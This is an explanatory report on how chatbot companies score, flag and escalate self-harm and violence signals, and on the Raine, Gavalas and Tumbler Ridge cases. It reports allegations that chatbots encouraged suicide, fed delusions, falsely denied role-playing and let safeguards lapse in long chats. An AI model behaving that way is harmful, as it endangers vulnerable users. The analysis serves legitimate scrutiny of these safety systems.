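# Automated flags without human escalation in chatbot self-harm and violence cases

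## What a flag is and the steps between it and a human decision

Companies that offer AI chatbots run software that checks conversations for signs of suicide, self-harm and planned violence. When the software finds such signs, it can put a mark, called a flag, on the message, the conversation or the account. The chatbot may then show a helpline number, the company may close the account, or an employee may read the conversation and decide to warn somebody. Sometimes nothing happens. Since August 2025, a series of lawsuits has accused chatbot companies of leaving users in danger, or people around them, without human help.

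Three cases matter most here. Matthew and Maria Raine, whose 16-year-old son died by suicide in April 2025, allege in their *First Amended Complaint* that OpenAI's software flagged his ChatGPT messages for self-harm many times and never stopped a conversation. OpenAI denies the allegations and points to his misuse of ChatGPT, according to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*. Joel Gavalas sued Google in March 2026 over the suicide of his son Jonathan, alleging in a complaint quoted by CBS News that "no human ever intervened". Google answers that its chatbot Gemini referred Jonathan to a crisis hotline many times, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Gemini Accused of Coaching Florida Man to Suicide*. In Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, an 18-year-old killed eight people in February 2026. OpenAI had banned her account eight months earlier without telling the police.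 O'Leary (2026), an OpenAI vice president, wrote to a Canadian minister that the company did not tell them because it had not identified "credible and imminent planning".

### From a message to a decision

The way from a message to a human decision has six steps:

1. Score the message.
2. Compare the score with a threshold.
3. Combine the result with earlier signals.
4. Put the case before a person.
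5. Decide what the law and company policy allow.
6. Act.

Companies divide this work up differently, and some leave steps out. An invented example shows what each step adds. A woman who has talked to a chatbot for months writes one night: "I don't think I'll be here by the summer, and I've stopped minding." (The numbers attached to her below are invented too.)

A classifier processes the message. It is software that scores a message, an image or a whole conversation against a category such as self-harm. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, describes its own as a small AI model that scans active conversations. The categories can be narrow. OpenAI's *Moderation*, a guide to a free classifier the company offers other developers, lists thirteen, including three for self-harm: content that promotes or depicts it, content in which the speaker expresses an intent to do it, and content that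 encourages it or explains how. The woman's message scores 0.62 on intent and close to zero on encouragement or instructions.

A score, usually a number between 0 and 1, measures the software's confidence that the text or image belongs in the category. That 0.62 therefore does not mean she has a 62 percent chance of coming to harm. In an example from OpenAI's guide, a single frame from a war film scores about 0.86 for violence, though nobody is in danger from it. Scores are a weaker indication of danger for violence than for self-harm, because the guide has a category for a speaker's intent to hurt themselves but no direct counterpart for intent to hurt others, the closest being threatening harassment.

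Classifiers also make mistakes. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) reports that the same classifier's area under the precision-recall curve is 0.826 for self-harm intent and 0.673 for self-harm instructions. This measure reaches 1 only if every item in a category scores higher than every item outside it. The figures come from public test data, so they are at best a rough guide to how a classifier performs on private conversations.

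The system next compares the score with a threshold and acts if the score is higher. Suppose the company has set the threshold at 0.5 and the message scores above it. The system then records a flag. Companies can choose other thresholds. *Understanding category_scores moderation values*, a developer's post on OpenAI's forum, describes an image flagged for violence at about 0.35. In the war-film example, a score of 0.38 for graphic violence produced no flag, so the threshold seems to differ between categories, unless OpenAI changed it between the two runs.

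A flag is an entry in a record, and it alerts nobody unless someone builds a process that acts on it. OpenAI advises developers to treat scores as signals for their own policy, which might mean filtering the content, sending it to a reviewer or intervening with the account. A count of flags in a court paper may include some that were not set off by anything the user wrote, because a chatbot's own refusal can trigger a flag if it discusses the harmful subject. Some flags also fall on people who are in no danger. These are false positives for the purpose of a rescue, even when the classifier works as intended. Anthropic's classifier, for instance, deliberately picks up fiction about suicide.

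So far the system has looked at one message. In the third step, it considers that message alongside the rest of the woman's account, which includes two flags from last month and an unflagged question from a week ago about who might take in her cat. Each is ambiguous alone, but together they look like signs that she is putting her affairs in order. OpenAI does some of this with "safety summaries", short notes on earlier conversations that a model writes and the company keeps for a limited time. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes these notes as a way to make the chatbot's answers more careful and does not mention passing them to reviewers. A system can therefore combine signals quite well without any person seeing the case.

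Escalation means passing a flagged case to someone with the authority to do more than the software can. This happens when a case first goes to a human reviewer, and again if it is handed to a more senior or more expert colleague. Cases wait in an ordered list, called a review queue, and review begins when a trained person reads the flagged material. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), its reviewers look at the flagged content, the surrounding conversation and patterns of behavior over time. They may dismiss the case or give it low priority, find a violation of the rules, or send it on for closer review. Cases with signs of serious real-world harm go to a deeper investigation with structured criteria. In the example, a reviewer reads back through the month, finds the question about the cat, and concludes that the danger is real.

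A reviewer who is convinced may still not be free to act. At the fifth step the reviewer, or somebody above them, has to check what privacy law lets the company disclose and what its own policy permits. One option is a referral, in which the company reports a user to the police or another authority on its own initiative rather than in response to a request. OpenAI's (2026) published policy on government requests covers responses to such requests, and allows disclosure under valid legal process or in an emergency involving a danger of death or serious injury. Company statements can confuse readers because they also use "threshold" for the standard a case must meet before a referral. That standard is a human judgment about planning and imminence with no number attached, so lowering the classifier's threshold does not change it.

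The company's policy in the example rules out contacting the police. But the woman had earlier named her sister as a trusted contact, an adult whom a ChatGPT user chooses to be notified if reviewers see a serious risk of self-harm. So the company sends the sister a short notice. Under the scheme in OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026), the notice gives the general reason and asks the contact to check in, but includes none of the conversation. The company aims to finish its review in under an hour, though the notice can help only if the sister sees it.

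### What a failure looks like from outside

Each step can fail in its own way, and each failure leaves a different trace.

| Step | What goes wrong | What an outsider could find |
|---|---|---|
| Score | The classifier rates a dangerous message too low | A worrying message with a low score and no flag |
| Threshold | The company sets the cut-off too high | A fairly high score, still no flag |
| Combine | The system treats every message as if it were the first | Many separate flags and no change in response as they pile up |
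| Review | The flag reaches nobody, or reaches them late | Flags without a reviewer's note, or a note dated after the harm |
| Decide | The reviewer sees danger but the rules do not allow more, or the reviewer misjudges it | A reviewer's note, perhaps a ban, and no call to anyone |
| Act | The company acts too late or too weakly | An unread notice, or a banned user back on a new account |

Most of these traces are in the company's records, which families and reporters cannot see. The first four failures are nearly impossible to tell apart from the conversation alone, because in each one a person writes about dying, the chatbot answers, and no one intervenes. In the Gavalas case, the family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, said it was not clear whether the most alarming conversations ever reached Google's human reviewers, Fortune (2026) reported. The complaint alleges that no "self-harm detection" took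 place, but according to AI Law Wiki's *Gavalas v Google Gemini Wrongful Death 2026*, it also counts 38 "sensitive query" flags on the account. Both could be true if Google's systems treat "sensitive query" flags and self-harm detection separately, in which case the alleged failure would have occurred somewhere after the flag.

The public knows more about Tumbler Ridge because OpenAI has described the sequence itself. By O'Leary's account, an automated system detected the account, and people reviewed whether it broke the rules and whether it warranted a referral. They banned it without making a referral, and the user later turned out to have a second account. If that is accurate, the early steps worked and the trouble lies in the last two. But this is a defendant's account. Survivors, witnesses and the provincial government are suing OpenAI for negligence, and on 3 December 2026 a judge ordered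 the release of the chat logs with narrow redactions, as CityNews' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports. The logs can show what the reviewers had in front of them but are unlikely to show why they decided as they did.

Companies sometimes admit that a particular step failed. In *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), OpenAI wrote that ChatGPT had let through content it should have blocked, usually because the classifier underestimated how severe the content was. Its remedy was to adjust the thresholds. Lowering a threshold can catch messages that were scored too low, but it also flags more harmless ones.

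### Reply, account, outside contact

News reports often conflate three different responses: what the chatbot replies, what the company does to the account, and whom the company contacts outside. "The system flagged him and the company responded" could describe any of them.

In the Gavalas case, Google has answered that Gemini gave out a hotline number many times. Those were automated replies, so the answer is compatible with the family's claim that no human intervened. Replies also become less reliable as a conversation goes on. OpenAI has acknowledged that ChatGPT may point to a hotline when a user first mentions suicide but, many messages later, give an answer that breaks its own safeguards.

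Claude has a version of this response that comes from outside the chatbot. When Anthropic's classifier detects a conversation about suicide or self-harm, a banner with helplines appears. *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude* explains that a separate detection system produces the banner, that using the resources has no consequences for the account, and that Anthropic does not send conversations to the helplines. After the banner appears, it does not appear again for about two hours. No reviewer is involved. Anthropic has internal procedures for assessing a user's risk, but its protocol on suicide and self-harm describes them as a response to concerns that arrive by routes other than the classifier, such as a report from another user.

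Measures against an account involve only the company and the user. OpenAI says that when it finds a bannable offense, it may disable the account, ban the user's other accounts and try to stop the user from opening new ones, and that users can appeal. A ban removes the user's access but does not warn a possible victim, and it may also prevent the company from seeing what the person does next.

Contact with someone outside the company is the rarest of the three, and seems to be what the lawsuits mostly mean by human intervention. That contact may be with the police, a parent or a trusted contact, depending largely on whom the user threatens.

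### Danger to oneself and danger to others

Companies have handled violence and self-harm separately. In August 2025, OpenAI said that when its systems detected a user planning to harm others, they sent the conversation to a small team that could ban the account and, if the threat was imminent, refer the case to the police. For users at risk of suicide, OpenAI described supportive replies and helplines but mentioned no human review. It said it was not referring these cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy.

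In the older cases, such as those from early 2025, a self-harm flag may have never reached a person because the self-harm track had no fourth step, not because that step failed. Whether a company should have built one is a separate question, and harder to answer than whether an employee missed an alert.

The tracks have since become more similar. In autumn 2025 OpenAI introduced parental controls, which may notify the parents of a teenager with a linked account if the system and human reviewers detect signs of acute distress. It added trusted contacts for adults in May 2026. Both work only if someone has set them up beforehand. If an adult has not named a contact, the response OpenAI describes still comes from the chatbot, which gives a helpline number and encourages them to call emergency services or someone they trust.

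## What the self-harm lawsuits say was flagged and what followed

When Adam Raine died in April 2025, ChatGPT had neither parental controls nor trusted contacts, so OpenAI had no built-in way to alert his parents. A large part of their lawsuit concerns whether OpenAI had reason to alert them based on what its software had flagged. The *First Amended Complaint* gives figures for how often the software flagged his messages between September 2024 and his death.

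### The count in the Raine case

The Raines allege that OpenAI's system flagged 377 messages for self-harm content, of which 181 scored above 50 percent and 23 above 90 percent. The last two counts are how many flags would have remained if the threshold had been 50 or 90 percent.

| Threshold | Messages still flagged | Share of the 377 | Messages dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| As counted in the complaint | 377 | 100% | 0 |
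| 0.5 | 181 | 48% | 196 |
| 0.9 | 23 | 6% | 354 |

More than half of the flags scored 0.5 or lower, so the threshold behind the count must have been below 0.5. Raising it to 0.9 removes 94 percent of the flags and leaves 23. That averages a little over one a week between the start of December 2024 and Adam's death, assuming nearly all of them fell in those months. A company that sent every message above 0.9 to a reviewer would have had many chances to notice him. This leaves aside how many other users' messages would also have gone to reviewers. The tally doesn't include dates for the highest scores, so they may have come mostly near the end.

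The Raines do describe a trend in all flags, from two or three a week in December to more than 20 a week by April. Their total suggests an even steeper rise, because a steady climb from three to 20 a week over those 19 weeks would produce only a little over 200 flags. Unless flags were much more frequent in the autumn than in December, some weeks must have had well over 20.

Adam's parents say his overall use of ChatGPT also rose, from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day by April, while his messages with self-harm language increased tenfold. Since both grew by about the same factor, the share of his messages that touched on self-harm may have hardly changed. A system that tracked the share of messages flagged might have registered almost no increase, even though the number of flags would have risen sharply. The count seems the better guide, because talking more about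 other things doesn't make a teenager who mentions suicide ten times as often any safer.

It is unclear who wrote the 377 flagged messages. The Raines count 213 mentions of suicide by Adam and 1,275 by ChatGPT, and allege that the software analyzed "every message". If that included ChatGPT's replies, some of the flagged messages may have been ChatGPT's. A flagged reply would be evidence more of how the product behaved than of what Adam was going through.

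The last item in the tally is a photograph that Adam uploaded on the night he died, showing preparations for suicide. The Raines allege that OpenAI's Moderation API, the classifier the company offers to other developers, scored it 0 percent for self-harm, so no usable threshold would have caught it. They say that "the system" had correctly recognized injuries in his earlier photographs, but they seem to use that term for both ChatGPT and the classifier. The complaint attributes the zero to the classifier, but elsewhere it says that ChatGPT recognized the injuries and carried on talking. ChatGPT's reply to the last photograph, as the Raines quote it, also acknowledged what he was asking. So the chatbot could apparently interpret an image correctly while the classifier missed the danger in it.

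### Why no conversation stopped

The Raines say that OpenAI's systems never ended a conversation with Adam, although the company had the means to do so. As evidence, they cite ChatGPT's refusal to reproduce the full text of recent books, which are under copyright, and its refusal when Adam asked for a picture of a famous person. These examples are weaker than the family suggests, because they show the chatbot refusing single requests rather than ending conversations. After refusing to make the picture, it offered to help with something else. Refusing to give harmful information also differs from ending a chat with someone in distress, which may itself do harm.

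OpenAI's handling of violence is a closer comparison. By August 2025 the company was sending conversations about harming others to a small team of reviewers, so it knew how to get conversations from its software to people. It described no such process for suicide. This supports the claim that human review was feasible, but it does not show when OpenAI set up the process for violence or whether that process could have handled the number of self-harm flags.

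The Raines blame deliberate policy. They allege that in May 2024 OpenAI replaced a rule that ChatGPT should refuse to discuss self-harm with an instruction to give users who raised the subject space to feel heard and not to quit the conversation. They say OpenAI then removed suicide and self-harm from its list of "disallowed content" in February 2025. Ostrovsky (2025) reported these changes as a relaxation of safeguards in the months before Adam's death. According to *News Alert* (2025), a one-page summary of the case, they shifted the family's claim from reckless indifference to intentional misconduct.

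If the allegation is right, the chatbot's rules required it to keep talking, which would help explain why hundreds of flags changed nothing. But the same rules, as quoted in the complaint, also barred ChatGPT from encouraging or enabling self-harm and required it to try to prevent imminent harm. Because the rules governed the chatbot's replies, they do not explain why OpenAI had no reviewer looking at the flags, if it had none.

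### Whether OpenAI had the scores at the time

The Raines allege that OpenAI's moderation technology scored each message and image in real time, and they present the flag count as what its systems recorded. The count would mean something different if somebody had produced it after Adam's death.

The alternative is that someone working for the family put his chat history through the public Moderation API after his death. That would have been easy. The API is free, and the family had found his conversations by searching his devices. In the paragraphs on monitoring, their lawyers do not explain how they obtained the scores, but several details suggest a later analysis:

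- The lawyers credit the zero for the last photograph to the Moderation API by name, and quote an accuracy figure for the same tool.
- They write that an analysis of whole conversations "would have revealed" warning signs if applied to Adam's chats. That is an account of what software could have found.
- The figures of 377, 181 and 23 were already in the suit as first filed in August 2025, as Tech Policy Press' *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* shows. Plaintiffs normally get a company's internal records only after they sue.
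- The counts of how often each side mentioned suicide could come from a simple text search.

The direct statement that the scoring happened live is also less firm than it sounds. At the start of the complaint, the Raines say they allege everything beyond their own acts and experiences "upon information and belief", a legal phrase for something a party believes without knowing it first-hand. This includes how ChatGPT works internally.

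The evidence is inconclusive, but these particular numbers seem more likely to have come from a later run. OpenAI probably also had live scores of some kind, since its admission that its classifier had underrated some content implies that it was running one. The live classifier may have been a different version or used a different threshold, so its scores for Adam's messages may have differed from those in the complaint. It may have flagged fewer than 377 messages, and it may have scored the last photograph above zero if it took the earlier conversation into account. OpenAI's own logs, with a time and software version for each score, could resolve this if the company has kept them.

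Whether OpenAI "knew" depends partly on when the messages were scored. If they were scored as they were sent, the company's computers held a record of the danger. That still would not show that any employee had read it, but the family could argue that a company cannot build a warning system, ignore its output and then say it did not know. If the messages were scored later, the scores show that OpenAI had a tool that could detect much of the danger. This supports an argument that it should have known, which is a weaker accusation than that it knew and did nothing. In that case, nobody would have seen the weekly rise at the time.

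ChatGPT probably did record one item in the tally during the conversations. The Raines allege that its memory feature, which saves details about a user for later chats, had stored Adam's age and his description of ChatGPT as his "primary lifeline". Neither entry is a self-harm score, but if both existed, OpenAI's systems had a record that a 16-year-old was relying heavily on a chatbot, regardless of what the classifier detected.

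The family's claims depend to different degrees on what OpenAI knew. Their strict product liability claim for defective design depends on whether the product was unsafe and does not require proof that anyone at OpenAI was aware of Adam. A later analysis could support that claim nearly as well as a live log, since it would show what a safer design might have caught. Knowledge matters more for negligence and most for intentional misconduct.

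### OpenAI's defense

OpenAI answered the suit in November 2025. It called Adam's death a tragedy but denied that ChatGPT had caused it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). The company said the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. It also said he had told ChatGPT about serious risk factors, including recurring suicidal thoughts, that began several years before he first used it. It argued that he had misused the product and broken its terms of use.

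A hundred referrals is a substantial number, and it is evidence that ChatGPT did not simply ignore what Adam wrote. Compared with the family's figures, it is roughly one referral for every four flagged messages, or one for every 13 times ChatGPT mentioned suicide. These ratios are rough because neither side has published a list that matches referrals to flags. OpenAI has said that such safeguards can weaken in long conversations, so it would help to know whether the referrals were concentrated in the winter or continued to the end.

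The referrals may also help the plaintiffs. Each one suggests that the chatbot had responded to a sign of danger, and a hundred of them make it harder to argue that the danger was hidden. Adam's earlier risk factors may likewise help both sides. They bear on causation, because a court has to consider whether he might have died without ChatGPT. But OpenAI learned of them from his chats, and a reviewer would have wanted to know about a history of suicidal thoughts when deciding how urgent his case was.

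The argument about terms of use concerns who is responsible and has little bearing on detection, since self-harm classifiers are meant to find users who break the rules on self-harm. None of these defenses includes a claim that a person at OpenAI reviewed Adam's conversations.

### Thirty-eight flags at Google

Joel Gavalas's suit against Google gives a smaller count, with less detail. He alleges that his son Jonathan's messages about self-harm and violence produced 38 "sensitive query" flags, and that Google never restricted the account or intervened in response, according to Chow (2026), in *Our Bond Is the Only Thing That's Real*. International Business Times UK's *Lawsuit Claims Google Gemini Chatbot Urged Florida Man to End His Life* dates the flags from August to early October 2025 and also reports the allegation that no human ever reviewed the exchanges. Miami Herald's *Lawsuit* puts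 all 38 within five weeks, or about one a day. Jonathan died on October 2, so the two accounts of the timing agree if the flags began in the last days of August.

News reports of the suit give no scores for these flags, so we can't repeat the exercise with thresholds. The label is also broad. International Business Times UK describes it as covering self-harm, violence or illegal activity, and Jonathan's conversations seem to have involved all three. According to AI Law Wiki's *Gavalas v Google LLC*, the lawsuit alleges that Gemini spent weeks drawing him into a delusion about spies and armed missions, and began to encourage suicide only on October 1. Many of the 38 flags may therefore have concerned violence or crime, so they can't be read as 38 warnings of suicide or compared directly with the 377 in the Raine case.

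This breadth makes it more plausible that Google handles such flags separately from self-harm detection. If so, the flags would be consistent with the complaint's statement, quoted by Fortune (2026), that "no self-harm detection was triggered". Timing could also explain the discrepancy. Insurance Business' *Google sued over killer AI claims* ties the allegation about missing detection to the final conversations. It reports that Gemini also failed in those conversations to escalate to human review or successfully direct Jonathan to emergency services. Google's systems could then have flagged him on many earlier days but not reacted to the last and most dangerous exchange.

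These explanations are compatible, and together they make the two statements consistent. They also narrow the allegation to a claim that Google's software detected something about Jonathan's account, but no process used that detection to protect him when he needed it. The lawyers may also have used "triggered" loosely, to mean that no detection had any effect. Google's internal records would show which systems ran and what each flag was for.

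In *Our statement on the Gavalas lawsuit*, Google replies that Gemini referred Jonathan to a crisis hotline many times. The statement gives no dates or number for the referrals and does not mention the 38 flags. It adds that Gemini told him it was an AI, and that Google's models generally do well in such conversations but are not perfect.

A chatbot can learn to give hotline referrals as part of its ordinary behavior, so a referral does not prove that a separate detection system was active. OpenAI describes its own hotline referrals as logic built into the model. If Gemini works similarly, it could have referred Jonathan to a hotline many times without any dedicated self-harm system reacting. The two sides seem to disagree about the last hours. The Miami Herald reports that the suit alleges Gemini offered no help then and encouraged him instead. Google's answer does not contradict that allegation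 unless Google says when the referrals took place.

Google has also said that the conversations were part of a fantasy role-play. If so, the company could reasonably have treated the flags as false positives. But Gavalas alleges that his son asked Gemini directly whether they were role-playing, and that Gemini answered no. A person reading that exchange would have had good reason to doubt that Jonathan thought it was a game. The dispute illustrates why a company might want people to read ambiguous cases. However, the Miami Herald notes that the suit does not include full transcripts, and more context could change how the exchange is interpreted.

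The allegation that nobody reviewed the exchanges is the hardest to assess without Google's records. The complaint states it as fact, but the family's own lawyer has said it is unclear whether anyone did, so it is safer to treat the question as unresolved for now.

The remedies Gavalas seeks include human review of crisis-level conversations and automatic shutdowns when the system flags self-harm content. Human review would fill the gap he alleges. It would also require Google to separate crises from other sensitive queries, because a label that covers both suicide and illegal activity is a poor way to prioritize conversations for review.

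### Suits that allege no review at all

The Raine and Gavalas cases rest partly on the number of flags. The plaintiffs in the Carrier and Lines suits, both against OpenAI, allege instead that nothing was sent for review. Law360's *OpenAI Hit With Another Suit Claiming ChatGPT Aided Suicide* reports that the plaintiff in the Carrier case is a Canadian mother suing in California state court over her daughter's suicide.

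The difference affects what each side has to prove. A plaintiff with a flag count can argue that the software worked and the company failed to act on the warning, but the company can question where the count came from. A plaintiff who alleges that no review took place avoids that challenge but has a harder time showing which step failed. However, if OpenAI had no process for sending self-harm flags to a reviewer, as its August 2025 description suggests, the same failure would apply to every self-harm case from that period, and a plaintiff would not need to show that anything went wrong with a particular user's account.

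Four private plaintiffs filed more suits in San Francisco on October 14, 2026, with help from Tech Justice Law, a litigation and advocacy group. The cases are named Gates, Works, Hill and Habib. On the same day, eight states announced their own suits against OpenAI: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. According to Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, the states' main charge is that OpenAI deceptively advertised its products as safe when they were harmful. The alleged harms include promoting suicide, assisting it or failing to discourage it.

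To prove deception, the states do not need to show that anyone's account was flagged, but they do have to compare what OpenAI told the public with how its products behaved. Moderation records could still be important evidence, because many serious flags that led to no action would be hard to reconcile with public assurances about safety. The records could also help OpenAI if they showed that its safeguards usually worked and that cases like those in the complaints were rare.

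The states also accuse OpenAI of collecting children's data without proper consent and without taking adequate steps to find out who is a child. This complicates the demand for better protection, because tracking a teenager's distress over several months requires storing sensitive information about them. A company could in principle satisfy both demands, since the privacy claim is about consent and age checks. But a company that responded to the suits by keeping less data about minors might find it harder to notice a pattern like the one the Raines describe.

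### Where the cases stand

The Raine case is now part of In re ChatGPT Product Liability Cases, a California proceeding that brings similar suits before one court. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), the motion to combine them dates from November 2025 and was heard on January 30, 2026. The motion covered eight cases, five of them over the deaths of people aged 16 to 48. In February, the court ordered twelve cases to be coordinated. Bernard and Hendrix report that Tech Justice Law expects its four new suits to join the proceeding, which already includes many of the group's earlier ones.

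Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* notes that the order to coordinate does not address the merits of any claim. Coverage of the proceeding mentions no trial date for the Raine case, and no court has yet decided whether the flag count is accurate or what it proves.

One open legal question is whether ChatGPT is a product. According to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026), OpenAI has called it a "software based service" in its filings, and a court that agreed could dismiss the product liability claims. The Raines would then have to rely more on negligence, which would make the origin of the scores more important. Lawyers disagree about the nearest precedent, Garcia, a Florida suit against the chatbot company Character.AI. In National Law Review's account, the court treated the chatbot as a product for claims about its design. According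 to Mondaq, the question is still open, and the parties settled before the court reached the merits.

OpenAI's knowledge may matter even more in four of the other coordinated cases, Lacey, Shamblin, Enneking and Ceccanti, which The Volokh Conspiracy lists as relying partly on a California law against deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide. It is hard to show that a company acted deliberately when no person there was aware of the user. A real-time record of flags would help those plaintiffs, but they would still have to connect it to somebody's decision.

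Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and then himself in August 2025, and his estate alleges in a related federal suit that ChatGPT had fed his delusions. OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the suit because the mother's estate was already suing in state court. Judge Richard Seeborg refused on April 13, 2026, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. He reasoned that whether ChatGPT caused the mother's death by encouraging harm to others is not necessarily the same question as whether it caused Soelberg's by encouraging self-harm. The ruling lets both suits continue and does not decide fault. It suggests that courts may examine safeguards against violence separately from safeguards against suicide, even when one conversation involved both.

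The Gavalas case is in federal court in Northern California and has moved more slowly. As of April 2026, AI Law Wiki recorded no answer or motion from Google, and the court had scheduled a first case management conference for June 2. No ruling appears to have been reported since. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Miami Herald that no court rulings yet set expectations for how chatbot developers should react to troubling exchanges, and that sooner or later a court will have to consider whether OpenAI and Google "owe anything to us, as users, to raise a flag". The Gavalas court may have to decide that question when the case reaches the merits, and the number of flags would not settle it.

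## Setting the score at which a flag calls for action

When a danger is rare, most of a classifier's flags for it can be wrong even if the classifier is very accurate. A footnote in OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) compares the problem to testing for a rare disease. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, even a highly accurate test may pick out more healthy people than sick ones.

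### Why most flags are wrong

In the same post, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. It warned that the figure could change materially as its methods improved, but it does not seem to have published a newer one. *Beyond the Flag* (Krishnan, Ahn and Kim, 2026) still used the estimate in September 2026, citing a total of more than 1.2 million people a week.

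Precision, the share of flags that are correct, depends on this base rate as well as on the classifier:

- correct flags = sensitivity × base rate
- wrong flags = (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)
- precision = correct flags ÷ (correct flags + wrong flags)

Among one million weekly users, a rate of 0.15 percent means that 1,500 show explicit signs of suicidal planning and 998,500 do not. A classifier with 90 percent sensitivity and 99 percent specificity would flag 1,350 of the 1,500 and miss 150. It would also flag 1 percent of everyone else, which is 9,985 people. About 12 percent of its 11,335 flags would be correct, because the 1 percent error rate applies to a group more than 600 times as large as the group showing signs of planning.

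The Raines' complaint cites an accuracy of 99.8 percent for OpenAI's classifier. If its sensitivity and specificity were both 99.8 percent, precision would rise to about 43 percent, and more than half of the flags would still be wrong.

| Sensitivity | Specificity | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99% | 1,350 | 9,985 | 12% |
| 99.8% | 99% | 1,497 | 9,985 | 13% |
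| 90% | 99.8% | 1,350 | 1,997 | 40% |
| 99.8% | 99.8% | 1,497 | 1,997 | 43% |

Nearly all of it comes from specificity. A single "accuracy" figure hides this, because accuracy usually means the share of all decisions that were correct. At this base rate, a program that never flagged anyone would be 99.85 percent accurate.

It also matters whether the system scores users or messages. OpenAI estimated that 0.05 percent of messages contain explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal thoughts or intent. On single messages, the classifier with 90 percent sensitivity and 99 percent specificity would have a precision of only 4 percent. A user's chance of being wrongly flagged also grows with each message. If a classifier wrongly flags one harmless message in 1,000, a user who sends 100 harmless messages a week has almost a 10 percent chance of at least one wrong flag. That assumes the errors are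 independent, but in practice they probably cluster on certain people, such as novelists, which would lower the figure. A specificity measured on messages therefore can't be used directly to calculate how many users will be wrongly flagged.

The base rate is uncertain because OpenAI has to detect these conversations to count them, and when true cases are rare, even a low rate of false positives can inflate the count. If its method wrongly counted one user in 1,000, those errors would make up two-thirds of the 0.15 percent. The first classifier in the table would have a precision of 4 percent if the true share were 0.05 percent, and 21 percent if it were 0.3 percent.

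### Talk of suicide, present risk and later attempts

In these calculations, a flag is "correct" if the user's conversations contain explicit signs of planning or intent, whether or not the user is in immediate danger or attempts suicide in the coming year. A score can be designed to indicate talk of suicide, present risk or a later attempt, and a classifier that does well on one may do badly on another.

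Talk of suicide is the easiest danger for a classifier to detect because the evidence is in the text, but how often a classifier raises a flag depends heavily on how its makers define the categories. *AI Content Moderation in Therapy Conversations* (2026) compared three moderation models on the same therapy dialogues. OpenAI's model flagged 2 percent of the material as unsafe, Google's ShieldGemma flagged 1 percent, and Meta's Llama Guard 3 flagged 28 percent. About nine in ten of Llama Guard's flags fell into a category for specialized financial, medical or legal advice, which a therapist's ordinary suggestions can trigger, so its high rate is a very poor measure of how well it detects danger.

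Present risk is harder to judge, since it depends on whether the person has a plan, the means to carry it out and a time in mind. Krishnan and colleagues tested how well moderation scores reflect these differences. They collected 516 posts from r/SuicideWatch, a Reddit forum for people in crisis, and a psychiatrist sorted them into four levels:

1. The post mentions suicide without a clear sign of personal risk.
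2. The writer has passive thoughts of death or is in serious distress.
3. The writer has active suicidal thoughts, with signs such as considering a method.
4. The writer describes an attempt, past or imminent, or an acute crisis.

OpenAI's moderation classifier separated the lower two levels from the upper two fairly well, with an F1 score of 0.860. F1 combines precision and sensitivity, and its maximum is 1. But a program that called every post high-risk would have scored 0.79, because about 65 percent of the posts belonged to the upper levels. Averaged over all four levels, the classifier's F1 fell to 0.395, and it put too many posts in the most severe level. A general-purpose language model did better, at 0.562, when its instructions included a psychiatrist's definitions of the levels. The same psychiatrist wrote those instructions and rated the posts, which may have helped the model,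 and results from forum posts may not apply to chats. Still, the results are a reason not to treat messages with the highest moderation scores as emergencies, including the 23 that scored above 0.9 in the Raine case.

Researchers have tried for decades to predict later suicide attempts, mostly from medical records rather than conversations. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) pooled 53 studies covering 35 million records. In studies that followed groups of people over time, the algorithms flagged 45 percent of those who later died by suicide and 46 percent of those who later needed hospital treatment for self-harm. Specificity was 95 percent for both outcomes, and precision was about 6 percent for suicide and 17 percent for self-harm.

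These low figures come from studies of patients, who are at higher risk than most people, and precision would be even lower in the general population. About one person in 10,000 there dies by suicide each year, and Spittal and colleagues calculate a precision of about 0.1 percent, meaning that about 999 of every 1,000 flags would fall on someone who does not die by suicide that year. They conclude that the algorithms do no better than older questionnaires and are too inaccurate for screening patients or deciding who gets treatment.

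Other reviews are more positive. *The use of machine learning on administrative and survey data* reports an average precision of 41 percent across 46 studies, ranging from 2 to 100 percent. That average is raised by including studies of suicidal thoughts, which are far more common than suicidal behavior. Study design can also inflate precision because, as Spittal and colleagues point out, researchers often build samples in which half the people are cases. *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide* (2025) identifies five models that performed well on data from outside the original studies, but a model can perform well and still have low precision. If it correctly gives someone a 2 percent chance of an attempt, the prediction is good, but a 2 percent chance would not justify sending an ambulance.

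Someone who reads a flagged chat has to judge whether the user seems to be in danger now, which is easier than making the predictions these models make. The 6 percent is therefore better read as a guide to what would happen if a company used scores to decide which of its users are likely to die, not as a forecast of how many flagged conversations would turn out to be serious.

### Recent tests on chatbot messages

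Published accuracy figures for the same classifier vary widely. In *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset*, Nelson, Wong and colleagues (2025) tested OpenAI's moderation model on 1,800 simulated messages, half of them about a mental health crisis. It flagged 41.9 percent of the crisis messages (its sensitivity) and left 99.9 percent of the others unflagged (its specificity). Sensitivity was low partly because the crises included abuse, neglect and psychosis, which OpenAI's categories do not cover. On 794 messages from a second dataset, which focused on suicide and self-harm, sensitivity rose to 88.2 percent but specificity fell to 89.9 percent.

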